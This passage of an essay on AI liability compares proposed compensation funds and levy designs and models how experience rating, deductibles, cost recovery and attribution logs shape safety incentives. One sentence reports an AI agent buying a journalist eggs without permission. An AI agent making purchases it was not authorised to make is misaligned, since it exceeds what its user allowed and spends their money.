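Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) discuss levies most fully, in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*. Their fund, modelled on the schemes that protect bank depositors, would pay when nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when a lawsuit would be too uncertain or expensive. AI firms would have to join and pay into a separate fund for each sector before any accident happened. Claimants who accepted an award would give up the right to sue. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer risk-rated levies to flat ones to guard against moral hazard, but leave the formula to each sector.

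Another part of their plan would weaken safety incentives. Courts sometimes test for carelessness with the Hand formula, under which a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social benefit of AI innovation, *U*, to the cost of the precaution, *B*, so that a firm is careless only if

*P × L > B + U*

where *P × L* is the expected harm. In the hospital example, the pharmacist's check costs $12,000 and prevents $27,000 of harm. If a court put *U* at $20,000, the hospital could skip the check without being careless. That would make sense if the check cost society those benefits, but the hospital can check the assistant's orders and still use the assistant.

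Yoshikawa (2020), in *Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scheme modelled on New Zealand's and funded from general taxation. It would cover all accidental injuries and abolish lawsuits over them, so AI firms would have no financial stake in the injuries they cause. Yoshikawa leaves safety to regulation but expects AI to become harder to regulate in advance as it grows more complex.

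A compensation fund proposed for the European Union in 2024 would cover death, physical injury and recognised psychological harm from AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The firm that puts the system on the market would contribute, or its distributor if that firm is outside the EU, because these firms have some control over the risk. In the dosing case, the hospital would pay nothing, so the fund would give it no reason to hire the pharmacist. The proposal gives no formula for contributions and calls for economic research into whether the fund would weaken prevention.

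Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) proposes public compensation for harm from regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Tran argues that a state that relaxes the rules shares responsibility for the results. Relaxed rules also make carelessness harder to prove, because a firm that followed them may have broken no duty. This already removes some of the firm's reasons to be careful, and public compensation could remove another. Tran's shorter paper, *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), leaves open whether the scheme would replace lawsuits and how the state and industry would divide the cost.

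Haykel, who proposes a "net" for harm by AI agents, warns that firms may underinvest in safety if a collective fund pays for their failures, and that the safest developers may leave a voluntary scheme to avoid subsidising the rest. Possible remedies include still allowing lawsuits for serious harm and letting the fund recover its costs from the firms responsible.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares vaccine, nuclear and financial schemes without proposing a specific design. Tran warns that state backing can let firms keep the profits while the public bears the losses. Tran also considers layered cover like that under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, where private insurance provides at least €700m, the national government at least €500m more, and a group of states at least €300m after that. At those minimums, an operator that limited a €1.5bn accident to €700m would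 save the public €800m, but its own insurer would still pay €700m.

| Proposal | Who pays | What happens to lawsuits | Basis of the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for unforeseeable harm | AI firms, sector by sector | Claimants who accept an award give them up | Risk, with the formula left open |
| Universal accident insurance | Taxpayers | Abolished for accidental injuries | No levy on AI firms |
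| EU fund for high-risk AI | Providers or distributors | Remain for property damage; unclear for injuries | Not specified |
| Sandbox compensation | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry | Undecided | Not specified |
| Net for AI agents | AI firms | Could remain for serious harm | Claims data that do not yet exist |
| Layered international cover | Insurers, then states | Under the nuclear model, victims claim only against the operator | Not specified |

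South Africa's draft AI policy of April 2026 included an AI Insurance Superfund for cases where liability is hard to determine, TechCentral reported. It was modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund, which is funded by a fuel levy that does not vary with a driver's record. Daily Maverick (2026) found little in the draft about how the new fund's accounts would work. The minister withdrew the policy on 26 April because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027.

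By contrast, Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes, on deterrence grounds, that manufacturers and deployers bear the cost of all physical injuries from their AI systems, whether or not they were careless. Logue thinks they can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else who responds to incentives. Users respond poorly to incentives, partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for relying on a risky AI product. The firms would together pay for all the harm from their own product, however they divided the cost, whereas a fund with flat levies would not require this.

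### What the levy is charged on

Revenue is the easiest basis for a levy because firms already report it. A levy on revenue, like a fixed charge on each use, may reduce use without making each use safer. It can also penalise safety improvements that raise sales. If a better dose-checking program let the fine-tuner sell $1m more a year, it would owe $20,000 more under a 2% levy. A developer that gave its model away would pay nothing, however much harm the model caused.

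A levy on the computing used to train models would fall mainly on developers. It might slow the training of the largest models, which could help if those are the most dangerous. But safety training and testing also use computing, so the levy would make them more expensive unless the fund exempted them. The hospital would pay almost nothing because it trains no models, even though it decides whether a pharmacist reviews the orders.

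Risk is a better basis for the levy if the fund can measure it, as insurers could with Michigan's fuel tanks. A levy based on risk also gives firms a reason to take precautions even if they could not pay for an accident afterwards. Suppose a fine-tuner has $30m and a 1% chance each year of causing a $300m accident. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $1.5m of expected harm a year. If the fund billed the fine-tuner only after an accident, the precaution would save it $150,000 a year, because it cannot lose more than $30m. A levy equal to the expected harm, paid in advance, would fall by the full $1.5m.

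Erdélyi and Erdélyi also favour payment in advance, but for other reasons. They argue that it makes the fund more credible and that firms are more likely to see advance payment as fair. Bills sent after a disaster arrive when firms are least able to pay. The drawback is that the fund may collect money for accidents that never happen.

Setting levies by past claims doesn't require a theory of what makes AI dangerous. But a developer can earn money from a model for years before the claims arrive, and a small fine-tuner can close and reopen under a new name with a clean record. As in workers' compensation, firms might also fight claims instead of preventing injuries.

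### Charging each chain for its own accidents

Suppose a fund covers the earlier pool of 300 firms in 100 supply chains. It could charge each chain

*Z* × (the chain's own harm) + (1 − *Z*) × (average harm per chain)

and split the bill equally among the chain's three firms. This is the experience-rating formula from workers' compensation, applied to a chain instead of an employer.

If *Z* is 0.6, the chain pays for 60% of its own accidents and the pool covers the rest. Each firm then bears about 20% of the cost of its chain's accidents, so it spends about $4m a year on safety, compared with about $1,100 under a flat pool. Harm per chain falls from $898m to about $780m. Each firm pays $156m a year for its own chain's accidents and $104m towards the pooled cost of all chains' accidents.

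| *Z* | Each firm's stake | Each firm's spending | Harm per chain | Harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat pool) | 1/300 | about $1,100 | $898m | $898m |
| 0.6 | about 0.2 | about $4m | about $780m | about $790m |
| 1 | 1/3 | $11.1m | $700m | $733m |
| 3 | 0.99 | $99m | $304m | $600m |

*Z* can be greater than one. In the last row, each firm pays for all the harm in its own chain and receives a refund equal to two thirds of the average harm per chain. Under ordinary whole-harm liability, the state must fix the refund in advance, but here it comes from what the other chains pay. The fund therefore collects exactly what the victims lost each year, while each firm still pays for almost all of any additional harm in its own chain.

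This does not contradict Holmström's theorem. The fund observes each chain's harm separately. The stakes of all 300 firms still add up to one because each of the 297 firms outside a chain gains about two thirds of a cent when that chain causes another dollar of harm.

Those gains would discourage firms from helping one another. Suppose a developer invented a tool that would prevent $100m of harm a year in each of the other 99 chains. If *Z* were 3, giving the tool away would shrink the developer's refund by $66m a year. The developer would instead save $13m a year if *Z* were 0.6, because it would be helping to pay for the other chains' accidents.

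A high *Z* also brings back the problems of whole-harm liability: firms have an incentive to hide accidents, and a small fine-tuner could face bills it cannot pay. A *Z* somewhat below one is more realistic, but each firm would then pay less than a third of the cost of its own carelessness.

### Deductibles

By making firms pay the first part of each loss, a fund can give them a stake without rating them. In the three-firm example, where every accident costs $300m, a $60m deductible for each firm gives it a stake of 0.2, so each firm would spend the same $4m as when *Z* is 0.6. The fund should pay the victim in full and then bill the firms, so that the victim does not have to wait or bear the deductible.

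The deductible does much less to limit the size of a disaster. In a $10bn accident, $60m is 0.6% of the loss, and a firm would owe the same $60m if it reduced the damage to $5bn. A deductible set as a percentage of the loss would preserve the incentive to limit damage, but 20% of $10bn is $2bn, which would bankrupt most fine-tuners. Firms would also have a reason not to report accidents to the fund, as drivers do when they pay to repair a dented door themselves instead of making a claim.

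Guarantee schemes often limit what they pay claimants, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi list such limits among the tools an AI fund might consider. A bank depositor who could lose part of their savings has a reason to choose a sound bank. A hospital patient rarely chooses the AI model behind a prescription, so leaving part of the loss with the patient would do little to improve safety.

### Recovering money from careless firms

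Haykel offers the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as a model. The fund pays for damage when the responsible party cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from that party. An AI fund that did the same could compensate patients quickly and still make careless parties pay for the harm they cause.

The effect depends on how often the fund succeeds in recovering losses from careless hospitals. In the hospital example, a hospital without the pharmacist's check causes $45,000 of expected harm a year, and the check costs $12,000. If the fund recovered the full loss from careless hospitals and nothing from careful ones, it would need to succeed in about 27% of cases to make the check worth buying. If patients could prove only one case in ten, their claims would not be enough to justify the check. A fund might do better because it would see similar accidents at many hospitals and could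 afford expert investigators.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that investigating who was responsible makes no-fault schemes slower and more expensive. Paying the patient before investigating would avoid the delay but not the cost. The fund's managers might also prefer to raise everyone's levy rather than sue their own members. To prevent this, the law could require them to investigate every large claim and publish the result.

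### Lawsuits for the worst cases

A legislature could bar lawsuits except those for gross carelessness. This would restrain the worst firms without affecting the others. Suppose courts treated any firm in the example that spent less than $2m a year on safety as grossly careless and made it pay heavily. Under a flat pool, each firm would raise its safety spending from about $1,100 to $2m, and harm would fall from $898m to about $815m. If *Z* were 0.6, the rule would change nothing, because the firms would already be spending $4m.

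Haykel's version allows lawsuits for severe injuries, as no-fault car insurance does, rather than for severe carelessness. This probably weakens deterrence less, because few people sue over small losses anyway. In one of Haykel's examples, an OpenAI agent bought a journalist $31.43 of eggs without permission. Replacing lawsuits with a fund for losses like that would barely reduce firms' incentive to be careful. But if the patient in the dosing case had died, the family could still sue, and the firms would have to plan for such a lawsuit.

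### Minimum safety standards

A safety standard can make up for a flat levy if regulators know what to require. If a rule made each firm in the example spend $25m on useful precautions, harm would fall to $600m. Harm plus spending would total $675m, less than the $733m under equal thirds.

If half the spending went on paperwork that satisfied the regulator but prevented nothing, harm would be about $688m, and harm plus spending would be $763m. Firms would also have no reason to go beyond the standard or to look for precautions the regulator had not thought of. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard that applies only to the last firm in a chain can make the product less safe.

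A fund could make standards a condition of membership. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe Pearl's plan for a fund to compensate people hurt by self-driving cars, which manufacturers could join only if they shared data and took part in efforts to improve designs. Sharing data may improve safety more than the levy does, because every manufacturer could learn from one company's crash.

### Finding the part that failed

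Risk-rated levies need data that hardly anyone collects. Haykel calls the lack of claims data a critical bottleneck, and suggests a federal incident reporting programme and pilot funds in narrow areas such as AI agents that handle money. A pilot could give the fund more data about some firms than others. A single hospital would have too few dosing accidents for the fund to rate its risk, but a fine-tuner that supplied 500 hospitals, each with a 5% yearly risk of an accident, would have about 25 accidents a year, enough to reveal a serious problem.

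The fund must also work out which firm's part failed, and this is becoming harder as AI agents pass work to one another. In a 2026 blog post, Srinivasan describes systems in which one company's agent chooses other companies' agents while carrying out a task. No person selects the combination, and the systems usually keep no record of what the agents passed to one another. Srinivasan wants the law to require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that investigators could verify.

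In the dosing case, such a log might show that the hospital's system never sent the kidney results. If the results arrived and the assistant still recommended the standard dose, the log would not show whether the developer or the fine-tuner was responsible. Investigators could then put the same question to the developer's original model. If that model gave the right dose, the fine-tuning probably caused the error. This test requires the firms to keep old versions, and it fails if both models make the mistake, since either firm could then have prevented it.

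Even imperfect attribution can reduce harm. Suppose each accident results from one firm's lapse, and the fund bills the right firm 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. If the chain pays for all its accidents, each firm expects to bear 60% of the cost of its own lapses, instead of the third it would bear under an equal split. Each firm then spends $36m on safety, and harm falls from $700m to $540m. If the chain pays for only 60% of its accidents, harm falls to about $684m with the same billing accuracy.

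*Acting with AI* (2026) observes that fund proposals play down this kind of detailed fault allocation. That is sensible for paying victims, who should not have to wait until fault is allocated, but it is a mistake for setting levies, because the result above holds only if errors in allocating fault are random. If large developers could afford better lawyers and so never had to pay, their stake would be zero.

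Developers could also undo the fund's division of the levy through contracts that pass liability downstream, which the Future of Life Institute calls routine. If *Z* is 0.6 and the developer makes the fine-tuner reimburse the developer's share, the fine-tuner's stake would rise to 0.4 and the developer's would fall to zero. Harm would stay at about $780m, but the safety work would cost $20m instead of $12m.

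### Rating risks that have never happened

Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a crisis large enough to empty an AI fund was highly unlikely, which is one reason they expected advance payments to be enough. A fund that covers catastrophes cannot wait for claims before setting its levies, or assume that its savings will cover the loss. It would have to base its levies on other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, independent attempts to defeat its safeguards, the number of people and systems that depend on it, and near misses.

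Near misses are a promising basis for setting levies because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose one in every thousand becomes a catastrophe, and that a careful developer averages ten near misses a year and a careless one averages twenty. Catastrophes would be too rare for the fund to tell the two apart. But if the fund classed any developer with 15 or more near misses in a year as careless, it would classify each kind correctly about nine times in ten.

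That calculation assumes that near misses lead to catastrophes at the same rate for every developer and every new model, but nobody knows whether they do. It also assumes that developers report their near misses. If each report raised the levy, developers would report fewer and might stop looking for them. A fund could instead charge nothing for a near miss that a developer promptly reported and fixed, and impose a large penalty for one that an outside inspector found first. Developers would then have a reason to look for their own near misses, but the fund would have to tell careful developers from careless ones by what its inspectors found rather than by the number of reports.
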